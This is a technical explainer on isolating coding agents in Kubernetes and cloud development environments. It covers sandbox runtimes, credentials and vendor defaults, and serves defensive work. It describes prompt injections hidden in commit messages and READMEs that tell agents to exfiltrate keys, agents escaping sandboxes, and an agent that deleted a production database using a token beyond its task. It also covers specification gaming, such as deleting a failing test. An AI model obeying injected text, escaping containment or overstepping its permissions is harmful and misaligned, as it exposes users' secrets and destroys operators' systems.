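# Securing coding agents in Kubernetes and cloud development environments: measures and limits

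## How coding agents run in cloud-native systems and what can go wrong

A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code to finish a software task. A developer describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent works through the steps on its own. Many agents now run in cloud-native systems, where software is split into small packaged programs that run on clusters of machines, most often with the open-source platform Kubernetes. Agents there work close to source code, database passwords and the automated systems that release new versions to customers. Securing them mostly means limiting what they can reach, because nobody can yet guarantee what a model will do with the text it reads.

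### The agent loop

The model in a coding agent only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends over the network to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool calls, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of them.

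For example, a developer at a shop that runs its website on Kubernetes might ask an agent to fix a test that has started to fail for the "checkout" service, which takes payment. The model first generates a request to list the repository's files, then one to run the test. The agent adds the error message to the prompt. The model then requests the file where the error arose, proposes an edit and requests another test run. If the edit needs a newer version of a library, the model also requests a package download.

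Everything those commands print becomes input to the model, including text that strangers wrote. Bolin explains that Codex ranks the messages in the prompt by role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), which indicates how much weight each should have. But the model learns to respect this ranking in training and does so imperfectly, and nothing enforces it the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

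Limits on the commands themselves are firmer, but they may not cover every tool. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes, kernel functions and network addresses the code inside can reach. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Many agents also use MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, and Bolin notes that these have to enforce their own guardrails. An agent described as running in a sandbox may therefore take some actions outside it.

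### Containers, pods and the cluster

Kubernetes runs software in containers. A container is a group of processes packaged with the files it needs, and it sees only its own portion of the machine. The containers on a machine normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process in one container get into the others. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* cites recent kernel vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user become administrator as a reason not to rely on containers alone. It recommends microVMs instead, which are small, fast-starting virtual machines that each have their own kernel.

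Each machine in a Kubernetes cluster is a node. A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a node, is one or more containers that share a network address. Pods from different applications can run on the same node and therefore share its kernel.

Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, named compartments that typically hold the objects of one team or application. To change anything in the cluster, a person or program sends a request to the API server, which checks the sender's identity and permissions. A pod also has an identity, called its service account. Role-based access control (RBAC) rules determine what each identity may do to which objects.

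Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets, which pods can load when they start. According to the Kubernetes documentation, Secrets are stored unencrypted by default, and anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can use that right to read every Secret there. An agent with permission to launch a helper pod can therefore read all the passwords and keys stored as Secrets in that pod's namespace.

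Finally, the pipeline is the chain of automated jobs that builds, tests and releases code after a developer submits a change. A program called a runner executes the jobs, often in its own pods.

### Where agents run and what they can reach

Unless it is further restricted, an agent on a developer's laptop runs commands with the developer's own permissions. This is the starting point of *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Developers' machines tend to hold login keys for servers, files of API tokens and unpublished source code. If the developer also administers a production cluster from the laptop, the agent can too.

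Some products restrict agents more by default. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, commands that Codex runs can write only within the project folder, excluding a few protected directories, and have no network access. They can still read most of what the user can read, including API keys, because compilers and build tools depend on files all over the machine. The limits also apply to every process that a command starts, according to OpenAI's account of the Windows version.

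A cloud workspace is a remote machine, or an isolated slice of one, that a platform creates for a developer or for a single agent task. The developer's personal files stay on the laptop, which removes much of the exposure. The workspace still contains whatever the platform puts in it, usually including credentials, because an agent must log in to the code host to deliver its work. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes the most basic way to supply credentials, an API token in an environment variable or a mounted file, as arguably the simplest and also the least secure. Any code running in the workspace can read the token.

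Pods are more open by default than newcomers expect. If nobody names a service account for a pod, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default account and places a short-lived token for it inside the pod. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the default account can initially only discover which APIs the cluster offers. But if someone gives it extra rights because another pod in the namespace needs them, the agent's pod gets those rights too. Network access is less restricted. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod can open connections to any address unless a policy restricts it, and the same holds for incoming connections, as Kubernetes confirms for the 2026 release 1.36.

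The checkout agent only needs to write to one branch of one repository, download packages, call the model's API and use a test database. It doesn't need the production database, the payment provider's keys or the Kubernetes API. But a pod with default settings carries a token for the Kubernetes API, and it can contact any server on the internet and open connections to the live checkout service in the same cluster.

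Pipeline jobs are often the most dangerous place to run a coding agent. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, counts the credentials in build systems among the most powerful that a company owns. They include tokens for the source code, keys for cloud accounts and the keys that sign finished software. An agent that fixes failing builds may have all of them within reach. Vendors have begun to sandbox such agents, but the protection has gaps. GitLab runs agent jobs on its runners in a sandbox with network and file limits, but if the job's image lacks the sandbox program or the job lacks certain privileges, the agent runs without it and the only sign is a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make such jobs fail instead.

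### Three sources of harm

An attacker can hide instructions in an issue or a README that a coding agent reads as part of its work. The harness places that text in the prompt, and the model follows it. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never addresses the agent directly. NVIDIA's red team considers it the primary threat to coding agents. The team lists sources such as malicious repositories and pull requests, a project's commit history, instruction files that agents load automatically, and replies from malicious MCP servers. CNCF also lists dependency changelogs and build logs. The checkout agent cannot avoid such material, because it has to read the test's log, and a library from outside the company may have written part of that log.

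A successful injection makes the agent a confused deputy, a trusted component that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attacker needs no password or software flaw. Filters that look for suspicious text help somewhat, but CNCF argues convincingly that filtering alone will never be enough. An agent has to take some direction from what it reads, including error messages, so useful text can't be cleanly separated from harmful text.

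A compromised tool or package can do harm even when the model does exactly what its user wants, because the library it installs or the MCP server it calls may contain hostile code that runs with the agent's access. A recent flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, shows how such code can get past careful isolation. Docker Sandboxes keeps real credentials outside the microVM, and a proxy on the host machine adds them to outgoing requests. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs found that a modified third-party "agent kit" could cause the credentials to go to destinations the developer had never approved. The flaw affected 13 service integrations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, until it was fixed on 30 November 2026. The demonstration used a test credential, and the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

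An agent can also cause damage through its own mistake or overreach, without an attacker. On 24 April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its task was in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it itself, using a token that the company had meant for a limited purpose. The token carried broad permissions, the provider asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

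Both reports rest largely on the account of the founder, Jer Crane. Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", which deserves little weight because a model's explanation of its earlier output is just more output. The token's permissions matter more, because the same wrong guess would have produced an error message if the token had not allowed deleting production storage.

A smaller case from August 2026 shows the same pattern outside coding. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that was asked to book gym classes. It booked beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. Researchers call this specification gaming, where a system meets the literal goal in a way its user would have rejected. The checkout agent could do the same by deleting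 the failing test, since that also stops it failing.

CNCF's list of threat actors also includes malicious insiders and outsiders with stolen credentials, who would endanger the cluster with or without an agent. It is useful to separate the three sources that act through the agent because some defenses address only one of them. Better resistance to injected instructions doesn't protect against a poisoned library, and scanning libraries doesn't prevent a bad guess by the agent. Limiting what the agent's process can reach works against all three, because the API server treats a request the same way whatever caused it. The agent can still do harm within its permissions, such as writing bad code to a branch it is allowed to change.

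### The published guidance

NVIDIA's guidance dates from January 2026 and has the narrowest subject: coding agents that run commands, chiefly on developers' machines, and the worst that indirect prompt injection can achieve there. The red team treats three controls as mandatory. Block network connections to arbitrary sites, block file writes outside the project folder, and block all writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. Six further controls are recommendations:

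- prevent reads outside the project folder
- sandbox the whole code editor and everything it launches
- give the sandbox its own kernel
- ask the user afresh each time an action would break the isolation
- keep secrets out of the agent's environment and supply them from outside
- clear out sandboxes so that code and secrets do not pile up in them

The team based the list on its experience with attacks. The list excludes wrong or manipulated output from the agent, which the team leaves to the user.

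The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the official position of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six cyber agencies wrote it, and CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. It covers all kinds of agents in government, critical infrastructure and industry, so coding is only one of many applications, and it does not mention Kubernetes. The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how agents and tools depend on one another) and accountability. They organise their recommendations by stage, from design through development and deployment to operation. In one of the invented scenarios that illustrate the risks, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow,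 inherits the agent's excessive rights and approves payments, while the audit logs look normal.

The agencies' broadest and strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It is not obvious which coding tasks qualify. Fixing the checkout test looks low-risk if the agent has only the four kinds of access it needs, but less so if its pod also holds a production password. The PocketOS agent was also doing routine staging work. The credentials an agent can reach seem a better guide to the risk than the description of its task. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has kept to the guidance, referring organisations back to it in July and again after the gym incident in August.

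CNCF's threat model, from August 2026, is the closest fit for a company that runs Kubernetes. Its stated subject is "shadow AI", tools that staff adopt without approval or oversight, but most of the advice applies equally to approved agents. For each of the six stages a change passes through (laptop, source control, build pipeline, registry of finished software, delivery system and running cluster), it gives a main risk, a set of controls and open-source projects to implement them. The controls get stricter as the agent's powers grow. An agent that opens pull requests, as the checkout agent would, needs restricted repository permissions and mandatory review by a colleague. One that changes production by itself needs exceptional approval, access that expires and a kill switch. A CNCF document from March 2026 is a general checklist for agents on Kubernetes, and much of it (minimal privileges,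 signed images, no administrator accounts inside containers) would apply to any container.

| Measure | NVIDIA, January 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | CNCF, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Mandatory: no writes outside the project folder. Recommended: separate kernel | Sandboxes; separate domains for high-risk agents | Disposable workspace with its own kernel |
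| Network limits | Mandatory: known destinations only | Segmentation; human approval for outbound connections where errors are costly | Network policies; outbound traffic only to model and tool endpoints |
| Credentials | Recommended: supply secrets from outside the sandbox | Own identity for each agent; minimum rights; credentials that expire | Own identity for each agent; short-lived tokens; narrow RBAC |
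| Instruction files and tools | Mandatory: no agent writes to configuration files | Approved list of tools and versions | Inventory and approved list of tools and MCP servers |
| Pipeline separation | None | General supply-chain frameworks | Isolated jobs with temporary credentials |
| Review and deployment checks | User approval for each breach of isolation | Human approval for high-impact actions | Human review of every agent change; signed images; approval before release |
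| Logging and detection | None | Extensive logs that the agent cannot alter; anomaly detection | Runtime detection; audit trails |

Some cells under NVIDIA are empty because its subject is narrow, so a team that runs agents in pipelines would need to look elsewhere for those measures. CNCF has a less obvious gap. It recommends approved lists of tools but has no equivalent of NVIDIA's mandatory ban on agents changing their own configuration. A team that followed only CNCF could confine the checkout agent to one branch and still let it rewrite the instruction files there, which the next agent will load.

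## Isolating the code an agent runs

When the checkout agent runs the failing test, the test is an ordinary program on one of the shop's nodes. It opens files, starts other programs and sends data by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Isolation either makes the node's own kernel block more of these calls or has a different kernel handle them. Kubernetes supports three levels of isolation: a container with tightened settings, a container behind gVisor's substitute kernel, and a microVM. The tightened settings remain useful at the higher levels, so a team that moves up should keep them.

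### Hardened containers

Containers get their basic separation from Linux namespaces, which are unrelated to the Kubernetes namespaces that divide a cluster. A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one part of the system, such as the process list, the network interfaces or the file tree. A program in the checkout pod can't stop a process in a neighbouring pod because that process isn't in its list. Pods get this separation by default, but a pod's author can switch parts of it off, for instance by putting the pod directly on the node's network.

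The pod's author usually has to request the other protections. Running as a non-root user matters because many images start as root, and root inside a container normally has the same user ID as root on the node. A program that escapes the container would then have root's identity on the node. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, such as overriding file ownership, and the pod's author can drop them. A container normally keeps about a dozen, and compiling and testing code needs none.

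A system-call filter, known in Linux as seccomp, rejects requests that ordinary software rarely makes. The standard filter blocks a few dozen of more than 300 calls, so the agent cannot reach flaws in the kernel code behind them. A filter can be much tighter for a program whose system calls are known in advance, but a coding agent runs whatever the task requires. A read-only root filesystem stops the agent from changing the programs and libraries that came with its image. Kubernetes publishes a "restricted" profile that a cluster can enforce on a whole namespace. It requires the non-root user, the dropped capabilities and the filter, but not the read-only filesystem, so teams have to add that themselves.

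These settings hinder a coding agent more than they do a web server. Installing a system package requires root and writable system folders, so the image must already include the compiler and test tools, and the agent can add libraries only inside the project folder. That works for the checkout test, but less well for an agent that has to work on any repository in the company.

A hardened container still depends on the node's kernel and on the program that starts containers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a 2024 flaw in runc, the most common such program, that let a crafted container reach the node's files until a patch closed it. The survey also covers tests in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses that researchers had deliberately left in containers. Better-defended environments have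 failed too. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the node. Its main part, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls itself. When the checkout test asks to open a file, the Sentry deals with the request and makes only a narrow range of requests of its own to the node's kernel. A call that would trigger a flaw in the node's kernel usually never arrives there. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the Sentry first and then a way from the Sentry to the node.

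*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor's isolation below that of a full virtual machine because the Sentry still runs on the node's kernel. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so some programs that run in an ordinary container fail under it. If the checkout test fails only for this reason, an agent assigned to fix it may waste time changing correct code.

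### MicroVMs and Kata Containers

Kata Containers runs each pod in its own microVM, but the pod looks like any other to the rest of the cluster. The processor's virtualization features isolate the microVM from the node, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw gains control of only the pod's own kernel. To go further, it needs a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, and that software is much smaller than a Linux kernel. Several commercial services that host agents use Amazon's Firecracker, another microVM system, for the same purpose.

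The microVM boundary surrounds the whole pod, so containers in the same pod share a guest kernel and the microVM does not isolate them from each other. A helper container that holds a password the agent should not see therefore belongs in a separate pod.

Kata also doesn't change what the pod is allowed to do. The agent can use every credential and connection it has, just as it could in a plain container.

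### Start-up time and overhead

Published measurements come from very different settings, and few of them involve coding agents. The baseline is the time Kubernetes takes to start any new pod. Northflank, a hosting company, estimates how much time each runtime adds to that. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) timed Firecracker running two small functions without Kubernetes. The figures for gVisor in use come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents on Kubernetes.

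| What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a new pod | about 1 second | Kubernetes |
| Extra start-up time with gVisor | milliseconds | Northflank |
| Extra start-up time with Kata | 150 to 300 ms | Northflank |
| Firecracker start-up, average | 94 to 96 ms, or about 30 ms when pre-configured | *WebAssembly and Unikernels* |
| Opening a network connection under gVisor | 2 to 5 ms slower | *Caging the Agents* |
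| Reading files in sequence under gVisor | about 20 to 40% slower | *Caging the Agents* |

The healthcare team could ignore the slower file reads because its agents spend most of their time waiting for a model to respond, which takes 500 to 3,000 ms. But coding agents run builds and tests that open thousands of files. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents on Kubernetes, identifies programs that make many system calls as the ones for which gVisor adds the most overhead.

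Kata's runtime overhead is harder to estimate. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a web server under Kata handled less traffic than one under runc at almost every file size, but the tests were of confidential computing on ARM processors, and the gap may be smaller on ordinary servers. Each microVM also needs memory for a whole operating system. *Nanvix* (2026), which proposes a smaller design, found that the same application needed about ten times as much memory in a small Linux virtual machine as in its own.

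An extra 300 ms hardly matters for a task that takes several minutes. Slower builds could matter, and a team can check by timing its own test suite under each runtime.

### Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes was designed mainly for services that run as several interchangeable copies. An agent needs a single pod with its own files, and the pod may sit idle for hours between tasks. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (November 2025) introduced Agent Sandbox, a project for this case. It belongs to SIG Apps, the group of Kubernetes developers responsible for running applications. The project adds new kinds of objects to a cluster, along with a controller that watches those objects and creates the pods they describe.

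The pieces fit together in this order:

1. The cluster's owner installs gVisor or Kata on the nodes and registers it as a RuntimeClass, an object that gives the runtime a name. A pod selects the runtime by putting that name in one field.
2. A Sandbox object describes one pod. The controller creates the pod, gives it a fixed hostname and, on request, storage that survives restarts. It can also pause the pod, resume it or delete it at a set time.
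3. A SandboxTemplate is a reusable blueprint in which an administrator fixes the image, the runtime and the security settings.
4. A SandboxWarmPool keeps a number of sandboxes from one template running before anybody needs them.
5. A SandboxClaim is a request for one of these. The controller hands over a waiting sandbox and starts a replacement.

The warm pool removes the one-second wait and hides Kata's extra start-up time. Agent Sandbox's *Performance Assessment* puts the sustained limit at about 70 to 85 new sandboxes per second for one pool, far more than most companies need. Its load test passes if 90% of claims are ready within one second and 99% within five. These thresholds are targets, and the test uses no sandbox runtime unless the tester names one, so a pass is little evidence of how gVisor or Kata performs.

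According to Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart*, administrators own the template and users create the claim. If the program that launches the checkout agent is only allowed to create claims, neither a bug in it nor an injected instruction can produce a pod with weaker settings than the template's. This protection fails if the program is also allowed to create Sandbox objects or ordinary pods directly.

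Agent Sandbox's *Overview* describes it as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor and Kata. The first example there doesn't specify a runtime, so on a typical cluster it creates an ordinary container that shares the node's kernel. Given the project's name, a user could follow the example and wrongly believe that the agent is isolated. To prevent this, Agent Sandbox supplies a sample admission policy that makes the API server reject any Sandbox without a runtime, but the cluster's owner has to install it.

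The owner also has to provide machines that support the chosen runtime. Kata needs hardware virtualization. Cloud nodes are usually virtual machines already, so they must be able to run another virtual machine inside them, and not all can. gVisor has no such requirement, which makes it the practical choice on many clusters. A pod that names a missing runtime fails to start, so the mistake is at least visible.

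The owner also decides how long a sandbox lasts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new one for each session, because files left by one user's session can affect the next. Agent Sandbox allows this but also supports storage that lasts for weeks, which suits a developer's workspace better than a single task. The checkout agent should get a new claim, and the launcher should delete it once the pull request is open.

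The current version is 1.0.2, but its objects still carry the label v1beta1, which in Kubernetes means that their format may change. The format changed in June 2026, when a release candidate introduced v1beta1. Existing objects could not be carried over, and early users needed a clean installation. The software runs on Kubernetes 1.25 or later, but the developers recommend 1.29 because older clusters can drop some of its validation rules. Kaiser (2025) acknowledged at the launch, in *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads*, that Kata support was thinly documented. The project now has a separate guide to it.

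### Red Hat's test of two layers

In July, Red Hat (2026) published a test comparing a microVM with an application-layer sandbox, which restricts the agent's process but leaves it on the node's kernel. Eitan Geiger set up three pods on OpenShift 4.21, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, with the same image, coding agent (OpenCode) and model (Gemma4-31b).

One pod ran in a Kata microVM, which Red Hat sells as OpenShift sandboxed containers, and nothing filtered its network traffic. Another ran in NVIDIA's OpenShell, which limits the files an agent can use and sends its outgoing connections through a proxy that allows only listed destinations. The list contained only the model's address. The last pod ran OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

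The first attack was data exfiltration, the unauthorized sending of data to an outsider. It was based on a prompt injection, hidden in the commit message of a harmless-looking patch, that told the agent to send out its environment variables, which often include API keys. Geiger ran the command directly in each pod without involving the model, and a separate pod acted as the attacker and logged what it received. The pod that had only Kata sent all its variables to the attacker, while the proxy blocked the requests from the other two.

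The second attack used CVE-2026-31431, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a process in one container affect others on the same node. It was present in kernels from 2017 until the fix, and CISA lists it among the vulnerabilities that attackers have used. To see whether the damage spread, Geiger put a marker file in the image, ran the attack, and read the file from a new pod on the same node. With OpenShell alone, the file was altered, even though all of OpenShell's protections were on. In both pods with Kata, the attack failed and the file stayed intact.

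| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Kernel flaw (CVE-2026-31431) | Blocked | Reached another container | Blocked |

Only the combination stopped both attacks. Red Hat labels OpenShell's failure "host compromised", but the test showed only a changed file in another container, not control of the node. The failure is still serious because the same method could alter a program that another team's pod is about to run.

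The result shows convincingly that the two layers cover different things, but it doesn't measure how safe either one is. There were only two attacks, and each matched a known gap in one of the products. Running the command directly was a fair way to test the proxy, because it assumes that the model has already been fooled. But the test doesn't show how often that happens, or whether a blocked model would look for another way out. Red Hat also has an interest in the result, because it sells one of the products and develops others jointly with NVIDIA.

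It would have been worth testing a microVM with an ordinary Kubernetes network policy, which also blocks connections by destination and might have stopped the first attack without OpenShell. It would also have been worth testing a kernel flaw that works inside the microVM. In the combined pod, the proxy shares the guest kernel with the agent, so an attacker who took over that kernel might be able to switch off the proxy and then send the data. Network rules that the cluster enforces from outside the pod would not have this weakness.

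### Comparisons of sandbox tools

Developers who run agents outside a cluster can choose among many ready-made tools. On 23 November 2026, Amiet (2026) compared four of them for the security company Kudelski in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs, while nono and OpenShell run the agent on the machine's own kernel and rely on it to block forbidden actions. Red Hat tested the same distinction. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), nono uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, which restrict a process for as long as it runs.

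In *AI Insight #5* (September 2026), the German consulting firm TNG tested four sandboxes by telling coding agents to escape from them. The agents ran on Claude models with approval prompts switched off. The testers built a fake application with a file full of API keys and planted more fake secrets outside the project folder. None of the sandboxes blocked all six kinds of attack, which included reading the keys, writing outside the folder and sending data out.

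Claude Code's built-in sandbox protected well against unwanted writes but did not restrict reading or network access, and the agent sent the whole key file to an outside server. On Linux, nono could not protect a single file inside a folder the agent was allowed to use, and its network limits needed careful configuration. The other two sandboxes were TNG's own. One asks the user to approve each host and file, and it blocked access to the keys and to files outside the folder. The other is a Docker container in which the agent ran as root. The agent deleted the container's entire filesystem, but the host was unharmed. A non-root user and a read-only root filesystem would have prevented most of that damage. TNG published only a summary, and the details may already be out of date because tools like these change quickly.

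Rashidi's survey found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark. Some teams use lists of forbidden commands in place of a sandbox. The survey includes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method.

Layers can also interfere with each other. The sandbox GitLab uses has to create its own Linux namespaces, so hardening the container around an agent may disable the agent's sandbox. Teams should check the log after each change.

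Even if a sandbox works perfectly, the files an agent changes inside it can do harm outside it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters a code-formatting tool installed within the project, in a folder that Git usually ignores. The change doesn't show up in a review, and the developer's editor later runs the tool outside the sandbox. The checkout agent's pod has the same risk, but the risk is smaller if only the reviewed source code leaves the pod and everything else is deleted with it.

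### How many developers use a sandbox

Prasakis ran an informal online survey of 80 people before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs. Prasakis recruited them through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forums and chat channels. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) ran them in an isolated environment at the time, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) had never done so.

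The true share is probably lower, as Prasakis points out, because a third of the agent users worked in security. But the survey may also undercount, because 7 of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said that the one built into their agent was enough, so at least some of the 35 had some protection. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but sandboxes were probably not standard practice even in this group, which should have been among the first to adopt them.

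Twenty-one of the 35 had never considered a sandbox, and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. People who had tried one complained most often about networking and about having to set up their tools and logins again. In a cluster, the platform team can do this work once, in a template, and developers don't have to decide whether to use a sandbox. This is a good argument for running agents in a cluster, even though the survey covered developers' own machines and not pods.

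### Pod settings for the checkout agent

The fragment below applies these measures to the checkout agent, with Kata as the runtime. A cluster without virtualization support would use gVisor's name in the same field. Each setting needs testing, because not all runtimes apply them. For example, Fedora Magazine warns that the microVM runtime it recommends for laptops ignores the user set in the image and starts as root.

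The test database should run in its own pod. Many test suites try to start a database container themselves, which these settings prevent. A common workaround is to give the agent's pod access to the node's container service, but that effectively gives it control of the node and defeats the fragment's other protections. The fragment also doesn't restrict network access, so the agent can still connect to the live checkout service until the team adds network rules.

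```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: checkout-fix
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: kata               # own kernel; the cluster's owner sets this name
      automountServiceAccountToken: false  # no token for the Kubernetes API
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true                 # refuse to start as root
        runAsUser: 1000
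        fsGroup: 1000                      # lets this user write to the volumes below
        seccompProfile:
          type: RuntimeDefault             # standard system-call filter
      containers:
      - name: agent
        image: registry.example/checkout-agent:1.4   # compiler and test tools included
        env:
        - name: HOME
          value: /tmp                      # package managers need a writable home
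        securityContext:
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false  # programs cannot gain extra rights
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true     # the image's own files cannot change
          capabilities:
            drop: ["ALL"]                  # none of root's special powers
        resources:
          limits:
            cpu: "2"
            memory: 4Gi                    # a runaway test cannot starve the node
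        volumeMounts:
        - name: work
          mountPath: /workspace            # the repository, writable
        - name: tmp
          mountPath: /tmp
      volumes:                             # both vanish when the pod is deleted
      - name: work
        emptyDir: {}
      - name: tmp
        emptyDir: {}
```

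## Cloud development environments and hosted agents

The checkout agent's pod contains one image and one repository, and its files are deleted when the task ends. Developers usually want a workspace that keeps their tools, logins and unfinished branches, and many start the agent in the same terminal they use themselves. Some organisations run these workspaces on their own clusters with products such as Coder or Red Hat's OpenShift Dev Spaces. Others use hosted agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot agent or Claude Code on the web, which run in workspaces on the vendor's machines.

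### How a workspace starts

A workspace begins with an image that contains the operating system, compilers and test tools. In Coder, an administrator writes a template that specifies the image and the kind of machine to run it on, which may be a pod. OpenShift Dev Spaces reads much of this configuration from a file in the repository. The platform then clones the repository, runs a setup script that installs the project's libraries, and adds secrets, usually as environment variables. Finally, the developer opens a session through a browser or an editor, and an agent started there runs as another program in that session.

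Setup can take several minutes, so many platforms do it in advance. They run the setup script once, save the resulting disk and start later workspaces from the copy, which is known as a prebuild or a snapshot. Anthropic does this for Claude Code's cloud sessions if the script finishes within about five minutes. A slower script runs again for every new session.

According to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, if a setup step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work in the environment as it is. If the step that installs the checkout service's payment library failed, the agent would see a second error unrelated to the bug.

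### What the agent inherits from the developer

An agent in a workspace has the developer's permissions, as it does on a laptop, and these cover much more than files. *Codex CLI in GitHub Codespaces* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends Codespaces for agents partly because it supplies secrets as environment variables, so nobody has to save an API key in a settings file. This keeps keys out of the repository, but the agent and every test it runs can still read them.

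Command-line tools also save their logins. In the development containers that aibox's *OpenAI Codex CLI* describes, Codex's saved login survives a rebuild, so the developer signs in only once. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* notes that an agent's interactive sign-in can store credentials inside the sandbox, which Docker normally keeps outside it.

A coding agent can also use a key that it can't read. Docker Sandboxes can forward the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds the private keys for servers and code hosts. According to Docker's *Credentials*, processes in the sandbox can request signatures from the SSH agent but cannot copy the keys. While the SSH agent is forwarded, the coding agent can still log in to any server that accepts one of the keys and that the sandbox's network rules let it reach.

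OpenShift Dev Spaces puts the developer's own OpenShift token into the workspace so that the cluster's command-line tool works without a login. An agent there also inherits the developer's access to the cluster, which for a member of the checkout team may include permission to change the live service. Disabling the pod's service account token, as in the pod settings above, doesn't remove the developer's token.

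Hosted agents usually start from a fresh clone and so inherit less. But starting a Claude Code cloud session from the terminal uploads the local repository if it has no remote copy or Claude's GitHub app isn't installed on it. Anthropic says a full upload includes the history of all branches and any uncommitted changes to tracked files. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain credentials, but on native Windows it does not. On all three systems, a password committed years ago is uploaded with the history.

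In an organisation's own cluster, the simplest remedy is to give the agent a separate workspace, built from the same template as the developer's but without the developer's logins. This uses some memory and takes a little setup. NVIDIA's weaker alternative is to run the agent's tools as a different user where possible, which protects the developer's files only if the file permissions keep that user out.

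### Default settings of three hosted agents

The vendors document these defaults. The Copilot column describes sessions that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service.

| | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Container managed by OpenAI | New virtual machine on GitHub's runners | New virtual machine managed by Anthropic |
| Network during setup | Full internet access | Firewall does not apply | Allowlist of package registries and other common sites |
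| Network during the task | None | Allowlist, mainly package registries | Same allowlist as during setup |
| Secrets | Available to the setup script, removed before the agent starts | Environment variables during setup and task | A proxy outside the machine adds network secrets; the agent can read ordinary variables |
| How long state lasts | Cached container for up to 12 hours | The task | Setup snapshot for about seven days; a paused session's files until Anthropic reclaims the machine |
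| What the customer can log | Work log and list of changes | Session logs and audit events | Session transcript; optional telemetry export |

Codex has the strictest defaults while the model is running. During setup, however, the script has both internet access and the secrets, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. A malicious package can exploit this because many package managers run a package's own code during installation, whereas a malicious README can't because the model hasn't started. These defaults therefore protect the checkout project's secrets well from injected instructions but poorly from a compromised library. Removing the secrets after setup may also miss copies. If a setup script writes a registry password into a package manager's settings file, the agent can probably still read it there.

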